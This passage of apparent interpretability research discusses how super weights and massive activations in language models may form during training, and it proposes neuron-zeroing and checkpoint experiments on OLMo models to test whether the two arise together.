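Training adjusts the super weight and its neuron together. In the product Xᵢₖ Wⱼₖ, the gradient for the weight is proportional to the neuron's value, and the gradient passed back to the neuron is proportional to the weight. Growth in one therefore increases the gradient for the other, which could concentrate a massive activation in a single product. AdamW would weaken this effect because it rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. Without training pressure toward a massive activation, this growth may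 never start, so a super weight may not form.

V-scale probably also made the largest intermediate neuron values smaller, though the evidence from Chen and colleagues' compression tests is indirect. With 8-bit activations and one fixed range for each tensor, their ordinary 1-billion-weight model almost completely failed to retrieve facts from texts of 2,048 tokens, while the V-scale model kept much of this ability. The contrast was nearly the same when they compressed only the down projections, whose inputs are the intermediate neurons. A super weight with a smaller input would have less effect, but the tests don't show how much damage removing it would cause.

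Testing this requires a different search, because the procedure of Yu and colleagues relies on activation spikes, which these models mostly lack. Estimating each weight's importance from its gradient could also fail, because small changes to Llama-7B's super weight do little harm. A more reliable method would be to zero one neuron at a time, measure the loss on a few short texts, and then test the individual weights of any neuron that proves essential. A model the size of LLaMA2-7B has about 350,000 neurons, so the search is feasible. OLMo-2-7B would be a good first model to test because it is already public.

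If the search found an essential weight, super weights could exist without massive activations. Finding none would support the view that super weights matter because of the activations they create, although the search could miss essential weights outside the feed-forward blocks.

A test that takes less compute could show whether super weights and massive activations arise together. OLMo-1B has two listed super weights and public checkpoints from throughout its training. Measuring those two weights, their neurons' values and the activation in channel 1764 at each checkpoint would show which grows first.
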